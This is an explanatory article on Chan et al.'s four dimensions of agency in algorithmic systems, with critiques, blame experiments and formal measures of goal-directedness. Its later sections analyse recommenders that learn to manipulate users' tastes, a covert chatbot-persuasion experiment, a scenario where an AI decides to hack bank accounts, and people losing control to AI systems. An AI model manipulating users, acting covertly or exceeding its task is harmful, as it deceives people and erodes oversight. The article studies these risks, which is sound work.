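# Chan et al.'s four dimensions of agency in algorithmic systems

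## What the 2023 paper set out to do

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) is a paper by Alan Chan, Rebecca Salganik and 20 colleagues about software that pursues goals with little human direction. "Agentic" means having agency, which in everyday speech is the capacity to act for oneself. Scholars in different disciplines disagree about what that capacity requires. Chan and colleagues leave that question open and name four properties that make an algorithmic system more agentic, especially in combination: underspecification (the system can reach a goal without being told how), directness of impact (its actions take effect without a human in between), goal-directedness (it acts as if it were pursuing a measurable objective) and long-term planning (its decisions depend on one another over time). They worry that systems with more of these properties will cause widespread,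 delayed harm. The paper makes a conceptual argument and contains no original experiments.

Chan was then a doctoral student at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Many of the co-authors worked at the University of Cambridge, and others were from Toronto and from CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. They posted a preprint in February 2023, revised it in May and presented the paper in June at FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. In its notice of the paper (2023), CHAI summarized the thesis as the claim that AI systems are not "just another tool" when people give them agency.

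FAccT is a main conference for research on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE). FATE researchers have documented harm from algorithms in health care, finance, policing and recommendations. One of their best-known methods is the audit, in which they run cases from different groups of people through a system and measure which groups its errors harm. Audits usually happen after a system is deployed, so some FATE researchers work on anticipating harms. Shalaleh Rismani, one of Chan's 21 co-authors, also worked with Kathryn Henne and others on *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), a taxonomy meant to help practitioners foresee the consequences of what they build. Chan and colleagues try to anticipate harms from a class of systems defined by how the systems act, regardless of the field they are used in.

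Chan et al. want readers to anticipate that laboratories will build more agentic systems and that someone will then use them. They base the first prediction on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. They think more of the same training would probably yield systems that act over longer periods with less intervention, even without a technical breakthrough. They base the second on money, since a system that needs less supervision is cheaper to run. They also answer two objections. The first is that deployed AI often does not work, which might put buyers off; they reply that hype and investment have outweighed failure before. The second is that forecasting such systems makes them sound inevitable; they reply that a person can campaign to ban a use of AI while studying how to limit its damage, provided the framing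 is careful.

### Reinforcement learning and delegation

Two older ideas help to explain why the authors chose these four properties. Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system by rewarding the results of its actions. In much of machine learning, developers show the system examples with the right answers attached. In reinforcement learning they have no right answer to show. The system observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and finds itself in a new situation. Over many rounds it shifts towards actions that bring more reward in total. Textbooks commonly write the quantity to maximise as the expected value of

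r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ near 0, only immediate reward counts. With γ near 1, the system will give up reward now for more of it later.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly through reinforcement learning. Its move 37 in one game confused onlookers but turned out to be strong. Chan and colleagues cite the move as evidence that a system free to search for its own methods can find some that people would have missed. They describe reinforcement learning as being about the construction of agents. It fits three of their four dimensions, because the system is trained to maximize a measurable reward summed over time and the designer leaves the method open. The fourth, directness of impact, depends on where people choose to use the system. AlphaGo placed stones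 on a board, but Google and DeepMind have also used reinforcement learning to control the cooling of data centres, where an action affects real machines.

Economists use "agent" in a more familiar sense. In principal-agent theory, a principal delegates a task to an agent, as a shareholder does to a manager or a client to a lawyer. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal and may want something else. A shareholder who can't watch every decision therefore relies on contracts, bonuses and reports. Delegation saves effort only if the principal doesn't dictate each step, but leaving those steps to the agent is also risky.

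Chan and colleagues map the principal-agent relationship onto their dimensions. The agent acts for the principal over a long horizon without being told how, which covers most of what they mean by an agentic system. The analogy is looser for motives. Software gets its objective from its designers, whereas a manager has her own interests before she signs the contract, so the gap between what the principal wants and what the software does must have other causes. Chan and colleagues identify two: designers find it hard to write down the objective they have in mind, and a system that trained well on the correct objective may still behave quite differently in a new environment.

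### Agency by degrees

Chan et al. argue that algorithmic systems are becoming more agentic. Supporting that claim requires only comparisons, such as whether a system works from vaguer instructions than its predecessor or acts with fewer human checks. Researchers can make these comparisons long before anyone agrees that a "real" agent exists. A yes-or-no definition would have forced Chan et al. to favor one discipline's view over others and would have added little to their argument. They also hoped that others would turn the four properties into measurements, so that researchers could test whether harm rises with agency.

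Chan et al. deliberately leave out consciousness and moral agency (the capacity to bear moral responsibility for one's actions). A system can score high on all four properties without having either. They also don't offer the properties as an account of agency in humans. These exclusions keep the paper out of some very old disputes, but readers may object to using the word "agency" without its usual moral meaning.

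### Who answers for what the system does

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, had already objected to this sort of language. When people hear that a machine is autonomous, they credit it with something comparable to human autonomy. Such language also hides the people who make decisions at every stage of design and deployment, which Johnson and Verdicchio call "sociotechnical blindness". Chan and colleagues interpret them as saying that designers control what their artefacts do, and oppose this view.

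Chan et al. distinguish agency from the bugs that designers might blame for surprising behaviour. A bug is a departure from what the programmer meant to write, and she can correct it once she finds it. Agency in their sense includes cases in which everything works. AlphaGo's Move 37, for example, resulted from the goal and the learning method that the engineers had supplied, not from a malfunction. Chan et al. use the word "agency" to emphasize that machine-learning systems "are not fully under human control".

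That answers the claim about control but not the problem of sociotechnical blindness. The engineers still chose the goal, the training method and the occasion, and a reader who hears only that "AlphaGo found a move" may forget them. For this reason, the website AI Myths, a debunking project by Daniel Leufer and collaborators, lists "AI has agency" among its myths. One of its examples is the headline "AI can now design cities, but should we let it?" The researchers behind that story used machine learning to analyse which pictures of streets people found beautiful, and then to edit pictures of ugly streets to match. A reader told this would naturally ask who rated the streets, because if the raters were mostly young, white and middle class, the tool might simply further gentrification. Few readers will ask about the raters if they believe that an AI came up with the designs by itself. Mozilla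 Foundation's *Debunking 8 harmful myths about AI* says more bluntly that the myth "diffuses accountability" when a system does harm.

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), criticise the 2023 paper by name and deny that agency is something a system has more or less of. They argue that people grant one another the status of agent by holding one another to account. Borrowing from linguistic anthropology, they divide agency into flexibility (controlling and composing one's behaviour, and foreseeing how others will react) and accountability (being open to praise and blame, having entitlements, and having obligations). They examine six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research and find that all six include control but only one includes any element of accountability. They add that talk of "increasing agency" suits companies that may soon want to shift blame onto an opaque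 neural network, and they warn of "agency washing".

The conceptual half of this criticism is weaker than it looks. Directness of impact already depends on a system's surroundings, because the same model has less of it if a clerk must approve each action. So at least one of the four properties does not belong to the model alone. And if accountability were part of the definition, a system that acted widely while nobody answered for it would not count as an agent, though that is surely the case to worry about. The point about corporate incentives holds even if the conceptual half fails.

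Chan and colleagues reply that recognising agency in a system neither absolves people of responsibility nor shifts it, because principals are responsible for their agents. Under the legal doctrine of vicarious liability, for example, an employer is liable for harm that an employee does in the course of the job, even though the employee decided how to do the work. The critics also favour this doctrine. AI Myths suggests applying it to the owners of AI systems, and Timaite and Castelle cite legal scholars who think it suits an AI agent, which has no money of its own to pay damages. The two sides broadly agree on who should be held responsible, but they disagree about whether people will still assign responsibility that way once they see software as an agent, which experiments could test.

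### How people assign blame

For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), Carro and Lagnado ran five online studies with British and American participants. Participants read a story about a bank theft and rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution.

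In the first study, 50 people read that a user had asked a popular AI system to "generate money quickly" and that the system had decided by itself to hack bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the loss, and the AI 78 and the user 45 for blame. The standardised effect sizes were 0.78 for causation and 0.66 for blame. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

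The second study varied how much the AI decided, with about 160 people in three groups. When the user ordered the hack outright, participants mostly blamed the user. When the user named only the goal and the AI picked the means, the user's blame fell from 87 to 50 (effect size 1.36) and the AI's rose from 47 to 74 (0.86). Letting the AI choose its own goal as well made no significant further difference. In the 2023 paper's terms, greater underspecification took a large share of the blame off the person who delegated. This seems to count against the reply, though some of the drop must reflect another difference between the stories. The user who orders a hack is a criminal, while the user who asks for money has done nothing obviously wrong.

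The fourth study comes closest to the dispute because it includes the company that built the system. The table gives mean blame in this study and in the matching conditions of the second study.

| What participants read | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | absent |
| User asks for money, AI chooses the hack | 50 | 74 | absent |
| User orders the hack; developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
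| User asks for money, AI chooses the hack; developer had skipped proper tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Of the 159 people in the final sample, the 78 who read the last version blamed the developer more than the AI (effect size 0.46) and far more than the user (1.55). The developer's blame hardly depended on how much the AI had decided for itself. Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results count against the "responsibility gap", the fear that nobody will answer for what autonomous systems do. The third study fits this conclusion. It reversed the roles, with an AI giving the order and a human carrying out the hack, and participants rated the human's blame at 87, compared with 47 for an AI that had followed the same order.

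These results give the reply some support, though the employer analogy suggests a different human from the one people hold to account. The analogy points to the user, who delegates the task, but participants blamed him least, even though in this version he had gone shopping and left the system unsupervised.

How the AI is described may also affect blame, as the critics fear. In the fifth study, with 80 people in each condition, the story split the AI into a language model that plans and an "agentic tool" that acts. When the AI chose the means, the user's blame was only 28, compared with 50 in the second study. The comparison is imperfect because the second study's story also mentioned the user's plans for a political campaign. But the first study's story had no campaign, and the user's blame was still 45.

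None of the five studies varies only the label, by describing the same system to one group as an "agent" and to another as a "tool". Vicarious liability matters most when an employer who has done nothing wrong must still pay, but in both versions of the fourth study the developer was at fault. No participant read about a developer who had both tested the system properly and acted on the results.

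## The four dimensions, defined and tested

Chan and colleagues define each dimension in a single sentence and give no scale for measuring it. Anyone rating a real system has to settle several questions the definitions leave open.

### Underspecification

Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal that operators or designers give it without being told concretely how. It depends on both how little the instructions specify and whether the system can succeed with them. A user who types "plan my holiday" into a spreadsheet hasn't specified any steps, but the spreadsheet gains no agency because it can't carry out the request. Developers increase underspecification when they widen the range of methods a system can find for itself, and reduce it when they write out the steps.

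Tax software is harder to score. The user asks for a finished return without specifying the method, but programmers wrote every rule in advance. The software scores high if only the user's instructions count. However, Chan and colleagues stress elsewhere that agency involves a lack of "explicit or low-level instructions", which suggests that the programmers' rules count too and that the software scores low.

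Chan et al. cite D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, for the term "underspecification", but that paper uses it differently, to describe training pipelines, meaning the data, model design and procedure that together produce a trained model. A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets the starting values, and then gave them "stress tests", for example on particular groups of patients or altered images. Models that had done equally well on the ordinary test data behaved differently on the stress tests, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

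A classifier from such a pipeline may only label scans, so it can have plenty of underspecification in the 2020 sense and almost no agency. In both senses, people have left part of the behaviour unsettled. An accident of training settles it in the classifier, while an agentic system settles it by searching for a method.

### Directness of impact

Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening. Giving a system the means to send emails, spend money or delete files raises it, and requiring a human to approve those actions lowers it.

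Suppose a company has an employee approve every payment that an AI system proposes, and the employee clicks through 300 a day without reading them. There is formally a human in the loop, but the approval step works as a check only if the employee would reject a bad payment. The company could test this by adding 100 bad payments to the queue and counting how many the employee stops. If the employee stops only two, the system's impact is nearly as direct as it would be with no approval step, although the step still records who approved each payment and slows the process a little.

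The definition of directness also leaves out the size of the effect, so a program that switches off a lamp can be as direct as one that switches off a power station.

### Goal-directedness

A system is goal-directed to the degree that it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. A thermostat set to 20°C fits this definition almost perfectly, because someone designed it to hold a temperature. Its low agency must come from the other dimensions. Its designers fixed its one rule, and it makes no plans.

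Next-word predictors, the basic form of language models, are harder to rate. Developers train them to give a high probability to the word that actually comes next, which is a quantifiable objective. But the text they produce may seem to express other goals. If the prompt opens with a merchant haggling over a carpet, the continuation will probably read as if someone wants a better price. A different prompt removes that goal. Chan and colleagues note that language models can simulate the human agents who wrote their training data, and they count this as a way for agency to emerge without anyone building it in. They don't say whether a rater should look at the fixed training objective or at the simulated character's goal, which lasts only as long as the conversation.

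### Long-term planning

The definition of long-term planning covers both linked decisions in pursuit of a goal and predictions over a long horizon. Taken literally, it includes a climate model that projects temperatures to 2100. The model's predictions extend further ahead than any chess program's, but it makes no decisions. It calculates what would follow from a given path of emissions, and scientists choose which paths to examine.

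Chan and colleagues cite research that gives some reason to include prediction. It shows that even simple predictive algorithms can, depending on how developers train them, shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. A program that forecasts which articles people will click can become more accurate by making readers more predictable. A climate model's forecast does not change the climate in this way. A narrower rule would count long-range prediction only when the system uses it to choose actions or when the system's output changes the thing it predicts. Under that rule, the climate model would score low.

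### Autonomy and automated decisions

AI researchers use "autonomy" in at least two senses. The roboticist George Bekey defined it as the ability to run without a human operator for a long time. In Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. A welding robot that repeats a programmed path all night is autonomous only in Bekey's sense. Chan and colleagues adopt Bekey's sense and match it mainly to directness of impact.

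Chan et al. then say that many factory robots are autonomous but do not have agency, because they stay inside the factory and affect only the product. This fits badly with their own scheme, which treats agency as a matter of degree and does not include the spread of a system's effects among its four properties. A better explanation under the scheme is that programmers specify such a robot's movements in detail, so its underspecification is low. It has a little agency, mostly from directness. Carro and Lagnado, whose studies of blame varied how much an AI decided for itself, instead treat autonomy as one component of agency.

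Automated decision-making means using algorithms to make decisions or enact policies without human intervention, for instance in courts or public services. It can involve little agency: a points formula that refuses every applicant below a cut-off acts directly, but officials wrote each of its steps. Chan and colleagues are interested in systems that are given a task but not a method for doing it, especially those that make decisions over long periods in open-ended environments. They say research on automated decisions had neglected such systems because few had reached the public, but they also report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed recommenders based on reinforcement learning in their products.

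### Ranking four systems

The 2023 paper has one worked comparison, about compiling a literature review. With a search engine, the user types queries, reads papers, follows up bibliographies and writes the document. A more agentic system needs only the topic. It searches and compiles the review by itself, and the user no longer chooses which papers are relevant. OpenAI's web-browsing model WebGPT could search and compile in this way to some extent.

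The table adds two systems. One is a recommender that uses reinforcement learning to keep people on a platform over weeks. The other is a present-day coding agent that takes a request such as "fix the login bug", edits files, runs tests and tries again. A developer reviews the change before release. The ratings are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
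|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | low | low | medium | low |
| Literature-review system | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Recommender | medium | high | high | medium |
| Coding agent | high | medium | medium | high |

One system is clearly more agentic than another only if it rates at least as high on all four dimensions and higher on at least one. By this rule, the literature-review system is more agentic than the search engine, and the recommender and the coding agent are both more agentic than the literature-review system. The rule can't rank the recommender against the coding agent because each rates higher on some dimensions. The recommender acts without anyone approving its choices and optimizes a precisely defined metric, but it can only pick items from a catalogue. The coding agent has much more freedom in how it does its task and more steps to coordinate.

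Chan and colleagues give no weights for the four dimensions, and the ranking of the two systems depends on them. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, each system totals 10. Doubling directness puts the recommender ahead, 13 to 12, while doubling underspecification puts the coding agent ahead by the same score. This method also treats the step from low to medium as equal to the step from medium to high, and it leaves out any combined effect, although Chan and colleagues say the properties raise agency "particularly in combination".

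The gap complicates the paper's suggestion that society might agree to ban systems above a certain threshold of agency from sectors such as health care or energy. A single threshold would require a single scale. Regulators could instead set a threshold for each dimension, or consider the pattern across all of them. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) describes the philosopher Leonard Dung's proposal for an "agency profile", which takes the second approach. *Active Inference* (2026) objects to linear "levels" of autonomy because autonomy has several dimensions.

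### Formal definitions

Researchers still have no standard definition of an AI agent, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents*. Several have tried to define one mathematically, usually starting from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Taking this stance means explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which is justified when it helps to predict what the thing will do.

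Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a contest between two descriptions. A "device" description is a rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" description is a goal, together with the assumption that the system pursues it fairly competently. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A and D are the probabilities that the agent and device descriptions assign to the observed actions. Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network is not. It merely maps a board position to a move, but a list of its weights would be enormous and "it wants to win at Go" is short.

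They tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the method gave a probability of about 99.9% that it was an agent. The probability stayed close to 100% when the triangle took 66 steps over a route that needed 36. The method classified the triangle as a device when it ran in circles and when it followed the walls, although an onlooker might have said that the triangle was trying to avoid them.

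Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that blocks a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but only because it happens to be the right size. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In their example, a mouse on ice goes left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right gets it 70% of the time. If the experimenters change that probability to 0.1 and let the mouse learn this, heading right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that is after cheese will go left instead. The rock isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

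By this test a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does qualify. The same goes for most reinforcement-learning systems, because the training process adapts but the finished policy is fixed. A coding agent complicates this, since it can read an error message and change its approach without retraining.

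The most direct answer to the call in the 2023 paper for ways to measure agency came from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, who cite that paper on the risks of agentic systems. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the degree to which a supposed goal predicts a system's actions better than chance:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

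Here π is the system's actual policy, d is a decision, s is what the system observes and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E_π is the average over its actual behaviour. Each candidate π′ reaches some level of success at the goal and is otherwise as random as possible, so that incompetent systems can still count as goal-directed.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on one side and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best candidate also goes towards it 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gives ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

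The score is always 0 for a goal that the system cannot affect. Its maximum grows with the number of decisions. Ten such choices could yield 6.9, so the same raw score can be high for one task and low for another. The choice of target matters even more, because any system that acts deterministically gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say there is little point in measuring a language model against the text it produces. The next-word predictor therefore remains unrated until someone specifies an effect outside the text to measure.

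### Whether goals depend on the observer

The words "acts as if" in the 2023 definition imply an observer, and two papers from 2025 argue that every measure of agency needs one. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat, stuck at 20°C, behaves as if its goal were 20°C. An observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations, to dismiss that goal as meaningless. The observer also has to decide what counts as part of the system. A coding agent might be the language model alone, or the model with its tools and the program that runs it, and its ratings for directness and planning would depend on that choice.

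Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some of their counterexamples are weak. In one, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, so random movement is as good as any strategy. If both moves lead to the same outcome, the formula gives 0, which seems right.

Their point about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, or anything yellow, and its behaviour may fit all of these equally well. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the problem. In a grid world with a cliff, they enlarged the target area from one square to four and measured the goal-directedness of the best possible policies. Measured against the true goal, it fell, because success had become easier and was therefore weaker evidence of trying. When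 they searched instead for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the policies looked as if they aimed only at the nearest target squares, which was not the goal the experimenters had set.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then used a second classifier to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. This is thin evidence against looking inside systems in general because, as they concede, the classifier may be at fault. They accept that measures of goal-directedness may still be useful if researchers state their assumptions. By that standard, anyone using the four dimensions would have to name the objective when rating goal-directedness.

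### Tests on a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both the behaviour and internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model was given a complete text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floors to mazes. For each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

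The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its behaviour also fitted a goal other than the one in the prompt.

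A wrong move may come from a lack of goal-directedness or from a mistaken picture of the grid. To separate these, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and its estimates of the model's and the goal's positions were on average less than two squares off. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been optimal on the reconstructed one. Overall, though, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, which makes it hard to treat the reconstruction as what the model "believed". The fit improved when the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, but extra candidates also give a move more chances to count as correct.

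They looked for plans in the same way. Their best probe, using activity recorded before the model began its written reasoning, predicted the next move 41.5% of the time and all of the next five moves 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1% for guessing. With activity recorded after the reasoning, accuracy on the next move rose to 66.5%, but sequences of five or more moves were easier to predict from the earlier activity. This is some evidence that the model planned several steps ahead, though the probe recovered only rough plans. The results don't establish that the model used this information to choose its moves. Its choices didn't change when the researchers altered the activity in a single layer, only when they altered all layers at once.

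## How more agency is supposed to lead to harm

The argument that more agency leads to harm has two premises. The first is that companies and governments will build and use more agentic systems. The second is that these systems will cause particular kinds of harm because they are more agentic. The second is harder to support. If the harms come from any software that millions of people share, rating systems on the four dimensions won't help anyone foresee them.

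### Why systems would become more agentic

Chan et al. give five reasons to expect agency to rise. The most obvious is profit, since a company saves on supervision and may get better results. Armed forces may expect an advantage over an enemy that has to wait for people to make decisions. Once one country uses such a system, its rivals may neglect safety in the rush to match it. Scientists want discovery and prestige. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", despite believing that political systems would use AI to terrorize people.

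The other two reasons are weak regulation and agency that emerges without anyone planning it. In early 2023 the draft EU AI Act sorted systems by the data they used and the setting they worked in, and Britain planned to regulate applications sector by sector. Neither approach covered the development of agentic systems. As for emergence, developers train language models to predict text, but researchers found that adding "let's think step-by-step" to a prompt greatly improved the models' multi-step reasoning, which long tasks require.

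Critics may object that this forecast makes agentic systems sound inevitable. The objection is part of a broader charge of techno-determinism, the view that technology develops along a fixed course and takes society with it. If people accept that view, developers escape accountability and regulation seems pointless. A focus on technology may also distract from the social causes of harm. Chan and colleagues accept that these dangers are real and that even research on reducing harm can add to them. They reply that people can study a system's harms while campaigning against it. Their own reasons for the forecast suggest a better reply, which is that it holds only while the current incentives last. Profit, military rivalry, prestige and weak regulation all depend on human choices, which a law or a treaty could change. Even emergent agency requires someone to pay for training the larger model.

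The forecast was also modest, since Chan et al. did not claim that systems far more agentic than those already in development would arrive soon. One later test suggests that agency has indeed risen. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects, most from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Half the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the 240 projects.

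Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The benchmark table on the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the model at 41.3% on the same index. The previous version scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

A freelance brief describes what the client wants and leaves much of the method open, so the rise is good evidence of greater underspecification and probably of longer planning. It is not evidence of more direct impact, because a person examines everything the agent produces. Chan et al. worry about slow effects on other people, but Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with people and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. The index also does not measure how widely companies use these systems, though Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as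 a model that works on ambiguous problems for days, which suggests that it expects customers to pay for agency.

### Small decisions that add up

A systemic harm is embedded throughout society, and a delayed harm appears some time after its cause. Chan and colleagues worry most about harms that are both, because even a system that makes only low-stakes decisions can cause them. Suppose software sets the rent on each of a million flats $10 a month too high. Few tenants would go to court over $10, but together they would lose $120 million a year.

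A person who approved each rent would probably miss the problem, because every figure would look reasonable and they would have to examine the total to see it. So directness of impact may not fully explain the problem, even though nobody reviews the decisions.

The paper's example is a rent-setting algorithm, owned by the Texas company RealPage, that reporters say might have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. Rico (2025) reports for the Associated Press that critics allege "algorithmic collusion", in which landlords used the software to follow one another's moves through confidential data and push rents higher.

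Agency probably had little to do with this. The software pursues a measurable objective, but ProPublica describes it as recommending rents, which leaves the decision to a landlord. If landlords accept the recommendations without reading them, the software's impact is direct in practice. But the legal case doesn't depend on how direct the impact is. The final judgment published by the Department of Justice cites section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and section 2, which forbids monopolization. Landlords could break the same law without software by sending their confidential rents to a clerk who did the calculations.

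The remedy also concerns shared information. In *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), MLex reports that RealPage will stop using competitors' nonpublic data to determine rents and stop training its models on data from active leases. Neither change would lower the software's rating on any of the four dimensions. The case would be better evidence about agency if investigators showed that the algorithm had learned, without being programmed to, that landlords earn more when they compete less, which would be an example of underspecification.

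The litigation has not established what the software did. MLex describes the approval of the federal settlement as final in its headline but preliminary in its summary. Tenants had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements of that suit, according to a filing of 15 October cited by Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The District of Columbia's case against RealPage and several landlords is still open. A judge there has cancelled the jury trial planned for March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

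### Systems that change their users

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are a better example, because long-term planning gives them a reason to do harm that a short-sighted system would lack. Suppose a video site has a user who clicks on half the cooking videos it shows him. It could instead start with a conspiracy video. He clicks on that with a probability of only 0.3, but seeing it changes his taste, and he then clicks on similar videos with a probability of 0.6. With the discount factor γ from the reward formula, the two strategies are worth

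cooking only: 0.5 / (1 − γ)

conspiracy: 0.3 + 0.6γ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.5, the total is 1.0 for leaving his taste alone and 0.9 for changing it, so the system does better by leaving it alone. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 5.0 and 5.7, so the system does better by changing his taste. The better choice switches at γ = 2/3. Nobody asked for the change, and the system needs no concept of manipulation to make it, only an objective that counts clicks over a long enough period.

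Chan and colleagues cite three studies, two of them by groups that included their own co-authors, showing that long-horizon systems have such incentives. Showing an incentive doesn't establish that it has an effect, and they acknowledge that measuring the effect in real recommenders is an open problem. The wider evidence on social media doesn't help much, because findings about its effects on mental health, polarisation and fake news conflict, and many of the suspected harms don't involve long-horizon algorithms.

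*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) has since tested part of the mechanism in a field experiment: whether a system that people use regularly can gradually change their minds without their noticing. The researchers gave registered voters from three US states a chatbot to use for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

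Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, those shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect was growing.

One reason is that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Forty per cent of the people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned it, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But this can't be the whole explanation. If the covert instruction had no effect on those people, its average effect on the rest was about 0.06 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.6), which is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

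These results count against the idea that hidden influence builds up simply because people keep using a system. They are less informative about agency, because the researchers wrote the method into the chatbot's instructions, let it raise the subject at most once in a relevant session, and didn't train it with rewards for succeeding. It was therefore low on underspecification and long-term planning, the properties that make the recommender dangerous. A recommender also chooses what the user sees, so it doesn't have to wait for a relevant session and can target whichever taste is easiest to change. A direct test would train one recommender to maximise tomorrow's clicks and another to maximise clicks over a year, and compare the effects on their users.

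### Who ends up in control

Chan et al. also worry that people could lose power to algorithmic systems, and with it collective self-governance, the ability of a community to decide together how to run itself. A government could hand tax policy to a system, or many organisations could each delegate a little more because they benefit from it, with none seeing enough risk to stop. People might then struggle to understand the system's decisions, because a single step in a long plan makes little sense without the rest. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people's consent loses its moral force if they don't know why those in authority decide as they do.

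More agency can make the reasons for a system's decisions harder to disclose. A secret points formula for welfare benefits also keeps the public from seeing how decisions are made, but officials could publish it. If a system has worked out its own plan, there may be nothing comparable to publish.

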